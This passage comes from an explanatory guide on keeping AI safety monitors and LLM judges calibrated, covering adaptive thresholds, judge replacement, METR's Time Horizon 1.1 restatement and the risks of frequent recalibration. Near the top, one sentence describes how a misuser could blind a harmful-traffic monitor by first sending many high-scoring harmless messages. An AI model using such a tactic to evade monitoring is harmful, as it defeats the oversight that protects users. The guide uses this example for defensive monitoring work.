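| At the start | 0 | 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Harmless traffic starts to score higher | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 9% | 75% |
| The threshold adapts | 1 | 3 | 3.33 | 1% | 37% |
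| Instead, harmful traffic starts to score lower | 0 | 2 | 2.33 | 1% | 37% |

With a fixed threshold, the change in harmless traffic would have caused nine times as many false alarms, and somebody would have investigated. The adaptive threshold removes that warning and halves recall. Someone planning misuse could cause this drop in recall on purpose by first sending many harmless messages that score high.

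The team can still notice the change in the third row if it records the threshold, which has moved from 2.33 to 3.33. It should therefore limit how far the software may move the threshold before a person investigates the cause. In the last row, neither the threshold nor the false-positive rate has moved, so only a set of known harmful cases, like the one described earlier, could reveal the drop.

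In both cases the monitor has become worse at separating harmful from harmless traffic, and no threshold can restore 75% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The team has to accept more false alarms or repair the classifier, for instance by realigning a probe with an updated model.

### Replacing a judge without breaking the record

Sometimes a team has to replace its judge because the provider is retiring it. To keep old and new scores comparable, the team runs both judges on the same items for a while before it switches. The average difference gives the conversion:

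shift = average of (new judge's score − old judge's score)

If the two judges score the same 300 replies and the differences average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the shift is 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.017. If each judge scored a different 300 replies, the margin would be almost twice as wide, at 0.032, because the two sets of replies would also differ in quality.

Adding 0.05 to the old scores puts them on the new judge's scale, but every converted score contains the same error in the estimated shift. Averaging a year of old scores doesn't reduce that error, so any comparison across the switch should include the margin of 0.017. These errors accumulate over several switches, as they do with chained baselines. If the team stores the replies as well as the scores, the newest judge can score the old replies directly.

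A single shift may also be wrong for part of the scale, as it was with the two Gemma judges, so the team should compare the judges separately on weak, middling and strong items. A chart of the scores should mark the date of the switch and label the two versions so that readers don't mistake the change of judge for a change in the product.

In January 2026, METR (2026) restated its series of time horizons in much this way. For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, it changed the tasks and the evaluation software at the same time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the open-source system Inspect.

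To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Time horizons rose for two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 122 to 164 minutes), and fell for three, including GPT-4o (from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes). Two models did significantly better under Vivaria. METR also ran three models on the new tasks, and their time horizons were nearly the same with both systems. METR concluded that the tasks and random variation explained most of the change.

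It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to run or were too weak to affect the trend. Even among the 14, some values moved a great deal:

| Model | Old version, minutes | New version, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Mixing values from the two versions would be misleading. GPT-5's time horizon is 16 times GPT-4's in the old version and 59 times in the new one, but dividing the new GPT-5 value by the old GPT-4 value gives 25. The new version also lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

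METR published the data for both versions and lists them separately on its results page. For the long-run trend, it combined old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest, and disclosed this. It also acknowledged that the new tasks probably measure a slightly different quantity, which no conversion can undo. The curve-fitting correction by METR (2026) then lowered recent values again, so even results labeled "Time Horizon 1.1" need a date.

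### The case against constant recalibration

Given these tools, a team might recalibrate every week or after every label. There are four good reasons not to.

Frequent recalibration chases noise, as the one-week window in the table above did. A minimum sample size helps, and so does correcting by only part of the measured bias. If the true bias varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best share to correct is

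share = 0.02² / (0.02² + standard error²)

With 285 labels the standard error is about 0.018, and the team should correct for 56% of the bias it measured. With 20 labels it should correct for only 8%, which is hardly worth doing. If the bias is known to grow steadily, the formula corrects too little, and the team should estimate the trend instead.

Recalibration can also fit recent cases at the expense of older ones. The risk is greater when a team re-optimizes a judge's prompt, because a prompt can change in far more ways than a single offset. Kong and colleagues started with about 900 labelled explanations, some of which experts had written to cover failures that rarely turn up in live samples. They add about 300 new ones a week, so after five weeks the additions make up more than 60% of the pool. A team that tuned only on the latest 300 would lose the examples of rare failures. Kong and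 colleagues keep the old examples and require a human review before a re-tuned judge goes into use. Requiring each new version to pass a fixed set of old cases would be a further safeguard.

A third objection is that constant correction hides drift. If a judge's scores drift upward by 0.01 a week and the team corrects them every week, the reported bias stays near zero. After a year the corrections add up to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then the judge probably gives most replies nearly full marks, and no offset can restore the difference between good and bad ones. Li observes that work on correcting judges mostly treats a judge's errors as fixed, so a team that adopts these corrections has to track changes in those errors separately.

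A team can track its corrections to a judge by logging each version's model, prompt, threshold and correction, along with the labels used to make that correction. It can also keep a frozen copy of the original judge and run it on a small sample of current items. The gap between the frozen and corrected scores shows how far the corrections have moved the scores. If the team doesn't control the model and the provider no longer offers it, the team has to use the old judge's stored scores on fixed items instead.

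The hardest objection to answer is that the human grades used as the reference drift too. If human graders become 0.03 more lenient, the corrected average in the first example rises from 0.74 to 0.77, although neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed. Minimum sample sizes don't help, because more labels from the same graders only measure their new standard more precisely. A frozen judge helps a little, because if its scores on a fixed set of replies stay the same while new human grades for those replies go up, the graders have become more lenient.

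To find this out, the team has to slip old replies back into the graders' queue without telling the graders. If a grader's two scores for the same reply typically differ by 0.2, the team needs about 350 regraded replies to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03, and these cost more than $1,200. A team that can't afford this every quarter could do it once a year, or before a decision that depends on comparing this year's scores with last year's.
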